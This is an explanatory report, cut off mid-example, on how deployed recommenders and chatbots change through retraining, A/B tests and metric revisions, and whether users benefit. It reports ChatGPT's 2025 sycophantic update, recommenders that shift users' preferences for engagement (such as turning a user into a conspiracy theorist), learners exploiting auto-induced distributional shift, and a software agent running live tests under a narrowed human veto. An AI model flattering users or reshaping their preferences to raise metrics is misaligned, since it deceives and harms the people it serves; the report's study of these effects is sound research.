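# Long-run effects of redesigning, A/B testing and retraining deployed AI systems, and how to tell whether users are served

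## How a deployed AI system keeps changing after launch

Two common kinds of commercial AI product are recommender systems, which pick videos, songs or posts for each user from a large catalogue, and chatbots, which reply to whatever the user types. After launch, firms retrain the model on fresh data, redesign the rest of the product, test new versions on some users and keep the versions that score better. Over the same months, users find out what the product is good for, learn to steer it, come to rely on it, or leave. Anyone judging whether the product does its users good is therefore judging something that keeps changing, and its parts change at very different speeds.

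### Seconds: the single recommendation or reply

The fastest changes happen while someone is using the system, and they require only new input to the model, not a change to the model itself. YouTube ranks videos for each viewer in real time, based on the device, the time of day and past habits. *GenPage* (Wang, Pan et al., 2026) describes a model that generates the whole Netflix homepage on request, a few rows at a time. Before the model generates the next rows, the system adds the user's latest actions on the earlier rows to the model's input. In a live test, those actions quickly changed the recommendations that followed, and their influence faded after a day or two. A chatbot's reply also depends on the conversation so far.

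The *learner* is the learning algorithm inside the product, such as a model that predicts whether a viewer will click on a video thumbnail, or a language model that a firm trains on users' ratings of its chatbot replies. A learner is *myopic* if it optimizes only the immediate outcome of each action. In a video feed, a myopic learner picks the video most likely to get a click now, even if that makes the viewer trust thumbnails less next month. In a chatbot, it picks the reply likely to get the best rating, even if that makes the user less able to manage without help. The version of GenPage that Netflix tested on live users is close to myopic, because it estimates the immediate value of each possible row or title and picks the highest at each step.

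A *horizon* is how far into the future someone looks at outcomes when judging an action or a version of a system. The horizon is seconds when a service counts clicks on a video, and six months when it checks whether viewers are still using it half a year later. A chatbot can get a thumbs-up at once, while the exam that a student prepared for with its help may be a term away. Which action looks best can depend on the horizon. The *Sona Technical Report* (2026), from engineers at the streaming service Yandex Music, notes that familiar tracks reliably keep people listening, but the benefit of discovering new favourites comes later.

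### Minutes to months: retraining

Yandex Music has one of the faster publicly documented retraining loops. Its system groups each listening event with the rest of the session over a 15-minute window, passes it to a continuous training process, and delivers new model weights (the numbers that training adjusts) every ten minutes. The median time from a listening event to an updated model is 45 minutes, and the 99th percentile is 60 minutes.

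Netflix updates its models more slowly. Wang and colleagues report that each day the firm continues training the previous day's model on a mix of the latest day's data and a sample of older data, and at longer intervals it repeats the large training run on a broad stretch of history. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) describes a design that makes small local adjustments within the hour, synchronizes all the model's parameters hourly, and fully retrains the model over days or weeks when something fundamental changes, such as the architecture. Many firms are much slower. According to *When to Retrain* (2026), industrial retraining pipelines take hours to days from end to end, and firms tend to run them on a fixed schedule because it is predictable.

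The best-documented chatbot case is GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which changed more slowly still. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports five major updates in roughly a year. Each involved new post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a language model behaves. The model writes responses, the firm scores them by a set of reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Some assistants now change much faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a coding assistant whose makers ship a new version as often as every five hours.

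### Days to months: A/B tests and launch decisions

Retraining updates a system with new data without changing its design. Firms also change the design, for example by trying a different model architecture, a new page layout, or new standing instructions for a chatbot. To decide whether to launch such a change, they usually run an *A/B test*, an experiment that randomly assigns users to two or more versions of a product and compares their outcomes. If the outcomes differ by more than chance would produce, the firm can attribute the difference to the version, because users were assigned at random.

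Netflix tested five variants of GenPage against its existing homepage for 14 days. The best variant raised the measure Netflix uses to decide what to launch by 0.24 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 0.17 to 0.30), which Wang and colleagues call one of the largest gains from an algorithm in recent years. OpenAI similarly gives a candidate chatbot model to a small number of users and looks at thumbs up and down, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and patterns of use.

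Any such comparison needs a *metric*, a number that the firm computes from logged behaviour or surveys and uses to compare versions. Minutes watched per user is a metric for a video feed, and the share of rated replies with a thumbs-up is one for a chatbot. *Retention* is the metric that firms watch most closely when they think beyond the current session: the share of users who come back after a stated time. For a feed that could be the share of today's viewers who open it again tomorrow. For a chatbot, OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) mentions attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, on the ground that a return shows the product to be useful enough to come back to. (A return is also what one would see from a habit that the user regrets, so the inference is weaker than it looks.)

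Online platforms with more than ten million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year, or about 27 new ones a day at the low end, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026). The paper draws on a daylong workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. A typical experiment lasts between 3 days and 3 months, depending on the business. A social network may need less than a week, while a travel site has to wait for people to book. In a 2019 survey cited in the paper, Gupta and colleagues found that most experiments across 13 organizations ran for two weeks or less.

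Participants all agreed that platforms prioritize long-term business results, which they usually monitor quarterly or even yearly, and that ordinary experiments cannot run long enough to observe those results directly. Firms therefore run short tests and extrapolate. When deciding whether to launch, they consider the resulting estimate along with costs and benefits that the metrics miss.

At least seven platforms have run some tests of a single feature for three months or more. A firm can also set up a *holdout*, a random group of users who stay on an old version, or go without a set of changes, for a long time. A video service might keep one viewer in a hundred on last winter's ranking for a year while everyone else receives each update, and a chatbot company might do the same with an earlier model. Facebook once withheld several of its content-quality rules from a random group of users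 and was still comparing their activity two years later. Holdouts are expensive to maintain and deny some users the improvements made in the meantime, so firms tend to reserve them for their most important changes.

A deployed system's model may also be replaced several times. On Yandex Music's smart-speaker stream, SONA is the fifth generation of the same general type of recommendation model. Each earlier generation's test measured its gain over what the previous models had already achieved, and in SONA's test the number of active users rose by 4.53 percent. Someone who has listened to the stream throughout has received recommendations from all five.

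### Years: revising the metrics

The definition of success changes most slowly. By YouTube's own account, it concluded in 2011 that a click on a video did not mean that anyone watched it, since a viewer looking for tennis highlights might click on one misleading thumbnail after another. In 2012 it added watch time to the signals behind its recommendations, and views immediately fell by 20 percent. YouTube kept the change because it believed that watch time was closer to what viewers valued. It later decided that watch time was not good enough either, because people also watch things late at night that they wish they had skipped. It then introduced "valued watchtime", which counts only time spent on videos that viewers rate with four or five stars in a survey. Because few people answer surveys, a model predicts everyone else's answers.

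Meta made a similar revision more recently. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports a survey that asked viewers how well a video matched their interests. Viewers confirmed only 48.3 percent of the matches identified by Meta's earlier rules. Meta trained a model on the survey answers, fed its predictions into the ranking, and tested the result on more than ten million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4 percent. Meta still reports the success of each use of the model in terms of retention, its top-tier metric, so the survey changed what the ranking optimizes for more than how Meta judges the outcome.

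When a firm changes its metric, the faster layers change too. At Netflix, an internal reward system scores every title on a user's page from that user's behaviour: a series finished in one night scores higher than a film watched for ten minutes, and an abandoned title gets a negative score. The firm tunes these scores through A/B tests, aiming to match long-term satisfaction, and then trains the learner on them. Even a learner that maximises only immediate value can thus be trained on targets that people chose for the longer term. How well this works depends on the tuning. During the GenPage test, Wang and colleagues saw unintended shifts in the mix of titles on users' pages, such as the balance between new and established ones. They suspect that the reward system, among other inherited parts, does not yet fit the new model.

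In April 2025, OpenAI launched an update that made ChatGPT excessively agreeable, and began to withdraw it three days later. Under pressure, the company revised its standards, announcing that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even when A/B tests look good. That August, OpenAI wrote that it was working on better measures of long-term usefulness.

The *development cycle* is the repeated sequence of redesign, A/B test, launch decision and retraining that surrounds the learner. Some papers call it the outer loop.

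### Notation for users and versions that change together

A few symbols make it easier to keep the users' side and the firm's side apart. Let t count periods, for instance days. Write s(t) for the user's state in period t, which takes in what the user expects of the product, wants from it and can do without it, and whether the user is still there at all. Write v(t) for the version of the whole system in that period, including the model's weights, the interface and the rules. The next state depends on both:

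s(t+1) = f(s(t), v(t))

The function f represents everything that a day with the product does to the user. This is a simplification, because chance and the rest of the user's life also matter, so f can be read as giving the probabilities of the possible next states. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) uses a finer-grained version, in which a user's hidden internal state updates after every list of recommendations. Users also influence the product, since v(t+1) depends on what users in state s(t) clicked, rated or ignored. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (2024) calls models that cover both directions of influence "formal interaction models".

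The logged metric m(s, v) is what the firm can record in a period when a user in state s uses version v, such as minutes watched or messages sent. The user benefit b(s, v) is how much better off the user is after that period, by a standard that isn't just product use. For a chatbot that helps with job applications, m might count the drafts the user requests, and b might reflect whether the user finds suitable work. Both depend on the user's state as well as the version. For example, a viewer who trusts a feed's thumbnails will click differently on the same feed from one who has learned to scroll past them.

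A system is *multi-period* when today's version changes tomorrow's user state, that is, when f(s, v) and f(s, v′) differ for some versions v and v′. This definition doesn't depend on what the learner optimizes, so a click predictor with a horizon of a few seconds meets it as soon as viewers learn anything from the videos it shows them. In simulations by Carroll and colleagues, a myopic recommender pulled users' preferences towards a single point, though less strongly than a recommender that optimized for long-term engagement. The simulated users followed an assumed model of preference change, so the result shows that this can happen but not how large the effect is in a real product. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment with real users in which the reactions of users and the algorithm over two months outweighed and even reversed the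 intervention's intended effect.

It is much easier to observe that users change than to show that the product changed them. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that people use ChatGPT more often and for a broader range of tasks over time. That fits a changing s(t), but the models also improved over the same period, and an aggregate trend cannot separate the two explanations.

### What a test compares, and what a judge needs to know

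Suppose a firm tests a new version v′ against the current version v. Both groups of users start in the same state on average, and from then on their states follow different paths, s′(t) and s(t). A two-week test estimates the sum, over 14 days, of

m(s′(t), v′) − m(s(t), v)

Someone who asks whether v′ serves users better needs the sum, over several months or years, of

b(s′(t), v′) − b(s(t), v)

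In an invented example, a user who fully trusts the thumbnails in a feed clicks 10 times a day under the current version and 10.2 times under a new version with more sensational ones. Each day with the new version lowers the user's trust, and the clicks with it, by 0.1 percent. Over a two-week test, the new version gets 1.3 percent more clicks. Its daily clicks fall below the old version's after about three weeks, and after six months they are 15 percent lower. The practitioners whom Sigerson and colleagues consulted had rarely seen such reversals, although they had often seen the size of an effect change.

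The standard problem in that industry paper is to use seven days of clicks, likes and return visits to predict how a change to a ranking algorithm will affect the number of daily active users six months later. The paper suggests that makers of chatbots may face a similar problem when they adjust a language model or its instructions. Even a perfect six-month prediction would still be about m. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system could overwrite a user's preferences entirely and still score well on standard engagement metrics, provided that the user stayed engaged. The judge needs to know about b, over months or years, for users whom the product has been changing all along.

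## Working out what the whole development cycle selects for

A firm may use a learner that maximizes only the next click, even though the firm wants users to return next month. By keeping the versions that score best, the firm adds a second layer of optimization around the learner, and this layer can select for effects much further in the future than the next click.

### How a longer horizon gets in

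Two hypothetical versions of a video feed are each built around a myopic click predictor. Version A gets 5 clicks a visit, and its users visit a steady 10 times a week. Version B gets 4 clicks a visit, and its users start at 10 visits a week, but their visits grow by 10 percent every week.

| Week | Clicks, A | Clicks, B | Total so far, A | Total so far, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
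| 2 | 50 | 44 | 100 | 84 |
| 3 | 50 | 48 | 150 | 132 |
| 4 | 50 | 53 | 200 | 186 |
| 5 | 50 | 59 | 250 | 244 |
| 6 | 50 | 64 | 300 | 309 |

A wins a one-week test by 50 clicks to 40. If the test adds up clicks over six weeks, B wins by about 309 to 300, though five weeks would not have been enough. Both learners optimized only for the next click, so the six-week horizon came from the people who decided how to compare the versions.

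The learner picks each action to raise the metric m immediately, while the firm picks the version v with the highest total m(s(t), v) over the test. Because the users' state s(t) depends on v, a version can win by showing videos that users are already more likely to click, or by changing users' state so that they click more.

This can happen even if the firm doesn't add up clicks over many weeks. Suppose it runs both versions for six weeks and compares only the clicks from the final week. B wins by 64 to 50, because its users have already spent five weeks with it and now make 16 visits a week.

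A firm can also build a long horizon into the learner's own reward by choosing an immediate signal because it predicts retention. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that ranks Netflix's catalogue for each member. As with the Netflix title scores described earlier, its reward signals steer it towards long-term value, which here is a proxy for satisfaction and retention.

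Spotify applies the idea more explicitly, in a recommender that combines two models, described in *Impatient Bandits* (2025). One predicts the chance that a user will briefly engage with a podcast or playlist if Spotify recommends it. The other, a "stickiness" model, predicts the number of days, out of the next 60, on which the user will come back to it. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a YouTube system that combines predictions of short-term behaviour into a list of videos meant to maximize long-term satisfaction. Meta has also chosen a reward by its link to retention (see the section on chatbots).

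Such rewards change what a short test selects for. If B's four clicks are the kind that usually come before a return visit and A's five are not, a test scored on predicted return visits can favour B in its first week.

### Incentives that are present but hidden

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, asked when a supposedly short-sighted learner begins to benefit from changing its own data. They introduced the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change in a learner's input data that the learner's own outputs cause. A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better, or by changing who its users are or what they like until they are easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues would count the second method as cheating in a news recommender. They add that such shifts can be welcome elsewhere.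 For example, a good collision alarm changes its own data by preventing the collisions it predicts.

Their definitions separate things that are easy to run together:

- An incentive for a behaviour is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would raise the learner's score.
- It is *revealed* if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* if not.
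- The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

If some types of reader are harder to predict than others, there is an incentive to drive them away. This incentive may stay hidden from a myopic learner, whose training ignores how today's articles affect who visits tomorrow. But a procedure that compares whole recommenders after a month captures that effect, so the incentive may be revealed to it. Even then, a recommender may not pursue the incentive, perhaps because it is too hard to learn which articles put off which readers.

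This makes the absence of bad behaviour hard to interpret, since a learner that leaves its users alone may just lack the capacity or training to do otherwise. Krueger and colleagues therefore built tests simple enough that they could expect a learner to pursue any incentive revealed to it.

For the outer loop they used *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel. After a set number of steps, called the interval, it scores every learner, replaces the learned parameters and settings of the worst fifth with those of the best fifth, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. This happens many times in a single run. A firm that tests versions, keeps the winners and builds variations on them does something similar, though usually with far fewer versions.

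### Two tests with very small learners

In the supervised test, the learner predicts two random numbers at every step, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers have a mean of zero, so the best prediction for the current step is zero for each. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number has no variance at the next step and becomes perfectly predictable. Predicting just above 0.5 adds a little over 0.25 to the expected squared error now. The learner fails the test to the extent that it predicts above 0.5, because it then gives up accuracy now to make its future task easier.

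The other test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, even though both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In this version, the agent plays against its own previous move, and the rewards are as follows.

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last step | 1/2 | 0 |

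Defecting always brings half a point more now and a full point less at the next step. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 a step, and one that always defects earns −1/2. The weight on future rewards is zero, so a truly myopic agent should defect, and defection counts as a pass. The names are slightly misleading, because "cooperation" is the failure here. An agent that cooperates gives up reward now for later reward that the designers meant it to ignore.

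Without an outer loop, the standard learners almost always passed both tests. With population-based training and a large population, they often failed, although the loss and rewards were unchanged. The prisoner's-dilemma test used populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. A larger population is more likely to contain an outlier that does unusually well by investing in its own future, which the outer loop then copies. Shorter intervals between copying steps also led to more failures, because the outer loop had more chances to copy.

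But the outer loop's long horizon can't be the whole explanation, because agents failed even when the interval was a single step. The paper suggests that a correlation also contributed: an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated a step ago, and is now collecting the benefit. In the paper's example, five agents all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defection and earns 1/2, so the outer loop copies it over another agent. At the next step the copy earns 1/2, but the original earns −1/2 because it defected the step before, and it comes last. The outer loop then copies one defector over the other, and the three cooperators survive.

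To separate the explanations, Krueger and colleagues ran two further experiments. In the first, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that directly maximized the summed reward over the interval. Cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one step, as one would expect if the longer horizon were the cause.

They then removed the outer loop and used Q-learning, which estimates the reward from each action and mostly takes the action with the higher estimate. Future rewards still had no weight, but in 3 of 5 runs the agent kept cooperating about 80 to 90 percent of the time. If its previous move were cooperation and defection equally often, defection would average a reward of 0 and cooperation −1/2, and the agent would defect. But the agent tends to repeat its moves, so its estimate for defection comes mostly from defecting after defection, which earns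 −1/2, and its estimate for cooperation comes mostly from cooperating after cooperation, which earns 0. The two estimates can end up nearly equal.

In a larger set of runs, however, the agent mostly cooperated in only 10 of 30, and only because the experimenters had given it an artificial memory of losing half a point by defecting and fixed its first state as cooperation. Without such a start, it always learned to defect. So setting the weight on the future to zero doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training goes wrong.

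The same correlation let version B win in week six on a single week of clicks. Neither the agent nor the firm looks ahead, but a version's score includes the effects of what that version did earlier.

### Context swapping and the toy news recommender

Krueger and colleagues also proposed a remedy, *context swapping*, which trains several learners in as many copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy during training. If a learner gives up reward now to improve its environment, the next learner in that copy gets the benefit, so the outer loop no longer selects for this behaviour. If there are more learners than moves between rounds of selection, no learner returns to the same copy before the next round.

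In both tests, this cut the unwanted behaviour almost to the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of 10 with an interval of one step, where agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. Every Q-learning run passed.

The authors then built a crude simulation of a news service, with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step the simulation draws a user, with loyal types more likely to appear. The recommender chooses an article for the top position, and the user clicks on an article according to their interests. The user type's loyalty changes in proportion to its interest in the top article, and its interest in that type of article always grows a little. The recommender is a small neural network trained only to predict the click.

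Every 10 steps, the outer loop copied the most accurate of its 20 recommenders without altering their settings. Across 20 trials with matched random seeds, it made predictions more accurate sooner. It also made the mix of users and their interests change faster, and the interests change more overall. Compared at the same level of accuracy, the outer loop changed users less than ordinary training did when accuracy was low, and more only when accuracy was above 60 percent. This suggests that only fairly strong predictors could exploit the incentive.

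Context swapping had no clear effect on the speed or size of the shifts under the outer loop, and it hampered ordinary training. The authors attribute this to the copies of the environment drifting apart, so that the best behaviour in one may be wrong in the next.

The simulated users were bound to change because the simulation's rules made them change. The experiment showed that selection between recommenders can speed up and enlarge that change, but only when the user types started out about equally common and loyalty changed faster than interests.

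### Changing users without an incentive to change them

The development cycle may reward versions for changing users, or a myopic system may change users although nothing rewards it for doing so. These two claims are easy to confuse, but either can be true without the other, and they call for different remedies. If the cycle rewards the change, the firm can alter how it selects versions, but hiding the incentive does nothing about a change that is a side effect.

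Krueger and colleagues concentrated on incentives, though they noted that a behaviour may still occur after its incentive is gone. Later work has put more weight on these side effects. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), a short conference paper, objects to keeping systems myopic as a safeguard because myopic systems also cause systematic, undesirable shifts in users' preferences. It proposes that designers estimate the shifts before deployment and train the system to avoid the unwanted ones.

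In the fuller 2022 version, Carroll and colleagues show how this might work. They train a model on past lists of recommendations and users' choices from them, assuming a rule for how preferences lead to choices. The model infers each user's preferences and predicts how they would change. The designer can then test a new recommender on simulated users and see what preferences they end up with. On simulated data, the model's predictions came close to those of an exact calculation that used the true rules of preference change.

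Deciding which shifts are bad is harder, so the authors start from shifts that seem fairly safe. One reference point is the preferences that a user has at the beginning. Another is the preferences that the user would develop under a recommender that picks at random, which they call natural preference shifts. They then ask how much the user would value the items chosen under the new recommender if the user had those reference preferences instead. The penalized training objective is a weighted sum:

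engagement under current preferences + ν₁ × value under initial preferences + ν₂ × value under natural preferences

The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the reference preferences count. The table gives cumulative scores for recommenders trained and judged with full knowledge of the simulated users. "Long-horizon" means that training maximized engagement over many steps.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
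|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The first row supports the claim about side effects. Training did not reward the myopic recommender for making users easier to satisfy later, yet its users ended up with choices they valued at 5.71 but would have valued at 1.99 under their initial preferences. Training for the long horizon made the gap much larger, as one would expect when training rewards making users easier to satisfy later.

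The penalty worked in this setting, but it also reduced engagement. Carroll and colleagues write that engagement fell "slightly", but for the long-horizon recommender it fell 30 percent, from 7.49 to 5.28. When they trained the penalized recommender on the learned model of users, as a real firm would have to, its scores were similar.

The authors had designed the simulation so that a long-horizon recommender would profit from moving preferences. The penalty itself carries a risk that Krueger and colleagues had pointed out: an incentive to preserve people's preferences can obstruct changes that come from good arguments or evidence. Using natural shifts as a reference softens this problem, but a user who learns to love opera through good recommendations would still count against the system if random ones would never have led there. (Which preferences should set the standard when they change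 is a question for the section on measuring benefit.)

### How strong is the selection likely to be?

The experiments with population-based training used up to 1,000 learners and constant copying. A firm's cycle is usually slower and noisier, and arguably selects only weakly for changes in users.

A standard result from statistics shows what matters. Suppose the firm tests K versions and keeps the one with the best result. Let τ be the standard deviation, across versions, of their true effect on the metric through changing users. Let σ be the standard deviation of everything else in the results, including chance. If both are independent and follow a normal distribution, the version that wins has an expected effect through changed users of

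e(K) × τ² / √(τ² + σ²)

where e(K) is the expected largest value among K draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.16 for 5 draws and 3.24 for 1,000. With τ = 1 and σ = 0, choosing among 1,000 versions gives a gain of 3.24. With σ = 3 the gain drops to 1.02, and with only 5 versions it drops further to 0.37. Ten such launches would still bring a total of 3.7, provided that their effects add up.

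Tests often compare only a few candidates, as Netflix's homepage test did, but large platforms run so many tests that the number can make up for weak selection in each.

Noise is a serious obstacle to selecting directly on long-run outcomes. *Multi-Objective Recommender Systems* (2022), a survey, reports that Netflix found it hard to attribute changes in retention to changes in its recommender, partly because retention was already high and a test would need very large samples. Firms get around this by using quicker signals that predict retention. Tests on these signals are less noisy, but they still select indirectly for long-run outcomes.

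People can also refuse to launch a version that wins its test, as OpenAI resolved to do after its sycophantic update. This works best when a reviewer can see the fault in the version itself. A feed that makes people slightly more dependent on it each month may look ordinary when reviewers decide whether to launch it.

A fourth consideration is an inference from the experiments on context swapping. Firms typically assign users to versions afresh for each new test, which may remove part of the reward for changing users, much as swapping does. Suppose the firm in the opening example reassigned everyone at random each week. Half of each group would then have come from version A and half from version B, so both groups would begin the week with the same average number of visits, and B's past effect on users would no longer count in its favour. A would win every week, by 5 clicks a visit to 4, even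 while B raised the number of visits for everyone.

Reassigning users between versions offers partial protection at best. If users stay in one group for a six-week test, B's delayed gains have time to appear in the results, and a year-long holdout allows more time. A metric that predicts retention can favour B from the first day, however often the firm reassigns users. Reassignment also affects only which version wins, not what B does to its users. Swapping also failed in the toy recommender, the one experiment that resembled a real product.

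Firms that run one- or two-week tests on immediate metrics and launch few versions therefore probably select only weakly for slow changes in users. Selection could be much stronger at firms that test many versions against a good predictor of retention.

### When software proposes the variants

Some firms now let software design the next version, which is changing both the number of candidates and the human checks. The most detailed account comes from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou. *A/B Agent* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model-based system that proposes changes to the company's e-commerce recommendations, reads the A/B test results and proposes the next change.

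The system breaks the records of past experiments into separate strategies, with their settings, results and risks, and files them by business area, stage of the recommendation process and objective. When an engineer asks for an improvement, it retrieves strategies that seem to fit and writes a new one. Five language-model judges criticize the draft, and the system revises it. After the live test, it compares the result with the results of the preceding version and its alternatives. It then adjusts the settings, or looks for a different strategy if progress has stalled. It adds both successes and failures to the archive.

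To rank the tested versions, the system computes a utility:

U = Σ wⱼΔⱼ − λ Σ wₖ max(0, −Δₖ)

The first sum runs over the core metrics that the firm wants to raise, and the second over guardrail metrics, which it doesn't want to harm. Each Δ is the measured change, scaled down when the evidence for it is weak, and the weights w and λ set the priorities. A fall in a guardrail metric lowers the score, but a rise has no effect.

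The core metric in the live test was sales value. The guardrails were watch time, sales from live streams, and sales value and orders across the whole platform. None of these metrics measures whether buyers were glad of their purchases. With watch time as a guardrail, a strategy that helped people find what they wanted and leave sooner would score worse.

Each round used 10 percent of real traffic, with a control group of the same size. The table shows changes relative to the control group, with confidence intervals in brackets.

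| Strategy | Days of tuning | Sales value | Orders | Watch time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, final | 14 | +2.68% (−0.22 to 5.58) | +2.25% (0.65 to 3.85) | −0.09% (−0.26 to 0.07) |
| Agent, round 1 | 1 | +1.12% (−3.38 to 5.62) | +1.54% (0.17 to 2.91) | −0.07% (−0.20 to 0.07) |
| Agent, round 2 | 1 | +2.57% (0.20 to 4.93) | +1.58% (−0.01 to 3.17) | −0.03% (−0.20 to 0.13) |
| Agent, round 3 | 2 | +2.90% (0.38 to 5.43) | +2.67% (1.10 to 4.25) | +0.09% (−0.08 to 0.25) |
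| Agent, round 4 | 2 | +3.25% (1.41 to 5.10) | +2.19% (1.04 to 3.34) | +0.02% (−0.10 to 0.15) |
| Agent, round 5 | 2 | +4.83% (2.38 to 7.27) | +1.05% (−0.43 to 2.54) | +0.08% (−0.08 to 0.23) |

The agent needed 8 days for five rounds, and the human experts needed 14 days for ten. The gain in speed looks solid. Whether the agent found a better strategy is less clear, because the intervals for its final result and the experts' overlap widely. If the two estimates are independent, the difference of 2.15 percentage points is uncertain by nearly 4 points either way. Jiang and colleagues stress that the last strategy improved every guardrail metric, but the intervals for all four metrics include zero.

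Automation affects several parts of the argument for weak selection. Rounds come faster, and the number of candidates can grow without more live tests because a language model can screen them first. An outside model's overall scores for strategies correlated at 0.67 with their online results. The human veto also becomes narrower. People at Kuaishou "only assess and intercept system-level risks" and neither edit the agent's strategies nor intervene in its judgments of benefit.

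Whether the stronger selection favours changing users depends on the period the metric covers. Kuaishou's rounds lasted a day or two, so they mostly selected for what shoppers do in that time. In the opening example, such a system would settle on version A sooner than human engineers would. If a firm gave it a metric like Spotify's predicted return days, it would search for versions that bring users back over two months.

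Related systems automate other parts of the cycle. Jiang and colleagues describe one that takes an idea through coding to a live test, and another that adjusts the learner's reward functions. Slingshot, a chatbot company discussed in a later section, also has an automated cycle.

### The dilemma about horizon

No horizon is automatically safe. Short horizons have a well-known weakness, which *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (2019) illustrates with a model of two kinds of content. "Chocolate" is immediately appealing but makes users less engaged over time, while "kale" is less attractive at first but tends to make them more engaged. A firm that compares versions after a few days will keep choosing the one with more chocolate, and would need a longer test to see the loss in engagement.

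*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three effects of lengthening the horizon, which reconciles earlier papers that had recommended opposite things. A longer horizon lets a system learn more kinds of influence, since it can't learn a ten-step way of changing someone if its training covers only five steps. It also gives influence more time to increase the reward. And it reveals delayed losses, provided that they eventually reduce the reward.

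Their two examples show opposite effects of a longer horizon. In one, clickbait raises engagement at once but leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations, so it is the best choice only at a horizon of one step. In the other, a system can turn a user named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The reward is −100 in the first step, because Bob still dislikes such content, and +100 in every later step, because he has come to like it. The total reward is therefore zero over two steps and positive over three or more.

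The paper also proves a more general result for a simple class of cases, in which a system can permanently switch a user from one set of preferences to another. If the average reward obtainable after the switch exceeds the best average obtainable without it, then every optimal policy makes the switch when the horizon is long enough. The theorem counts each reward by the preferences the user has at the time, roughly as a click log does.

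These results concern what a single system learns, but the same logic applies when a firm chooses between versions. The horizon is then set by the length of the test and the period the metric covers. Judging versions by retention after six months protects users from versions whose initial appeal fades within that time. But it also gives the development cycle time to reward versions that change what users want or make it harder for them to stop. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) points out that people may return to a service out of habit or compulsion, or for lack of an alternative.

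Version B's visits might grow because its users keep finding things they are glad to have watched, or equally because they have got out of the habit of doing anything else in the evening. In either case, the six-week total is 309 clicks, and extending the test to twelve weeks would widen B's lead, to about 855 clicks against 600, without showing which explanation is true.

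## Identifying how users adapt to the system

Visits to version B could grow for several reasons. Its users may have learned that its videos are usually worth opening. They may have clicked selectively, which trained the feed to offer them better ones. Their tastes or evening habits may have changed. Or the least interested people may have left, which raises the average among those who remain even if nobody behaves differently. These are all forms of *user adaptation*, meaning any change in users that the system causes. They can look the same on a dashboard, but they have different implications for whether users benefit and for what will happen when the firm next changes the product.

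### Learning what is worth attention

Users may change their behavior because they have learned what to expect from a product, even though their tastes are the same. The viewers in the earlier example lost trust in sensational thumbnails this way. Similarly, an office worker who discovers that a chatbot drafts letters well but gets dates wrong may stop asking it about dates. Google's users also learned to ignore poor advertisements, as the section on long-run tests describes.

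How fast users learn depends on how easy the problem is to notice. A crude trick may stop working after a few bad experiences, but if quality varies a lot from item to item, users may need weeks or months to notice that the average has dropped.

When users adapt to a system, the logs show their response to a type of item changing more with the number of such items they have already seen than with the date. Someone who goes away for a month should respond roughly as they did before they left. The change also outlasts its cause. If misleading thumbnails have made viewers wary, for example, they need some good experiences before they click again, even after the firm restores honest thumbnails.

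A viewer who clicks on fewer tennis highlights may still love tennis, so it helps to look at what she does after clicking. If she still finishes the tennis videos she opens, and still searches for tennis, she has probably become wary of the thumbnails. If she also abandons the videos she searched for, her interest has probably faded.

### Steering the recommender

Users also act to change what the system will offer them later. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) calls users *strategic* if they consider how their response to each recommendation will affect future ones, and *naive* if they respond in whatever way benefits them most at that moment, as a myopic learner would.

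In their model, the platform first commits to an algorithm and to a set of possible descriptions of the user. The user then chooses a way of responding. In every period the platform recommends something, observes the response and uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about which description fits. Eventually the belief settles on the description, or descriptions, closest to the observed behaviour. A strategic user anticipates this and chooses the behaviour that benefits them most once the belief has settled, after subtracting the effort of behaving unnaturally.

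The paper's main example is a film service that describes each user in one of three ways: as clicking only on horror, only on comedy, or on both. The platform gains 1 from every click. The user gains 1 by clicking on a film they like and loses 1 by clicking on one they dislike. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the catalogue has ten horror films and ten comedies, and that Ana likes six of the horror films and four of the comedies. The platform considers adding a filter that removes ten films it labels toxic: five of the horror films she likes and five of the comedies she dislikes. (The filter in the paper only makes such films rarer.) The table gives the share of recommendations she clicks on once the platform has settled on a description of her, excluding a few films it recommends at random.

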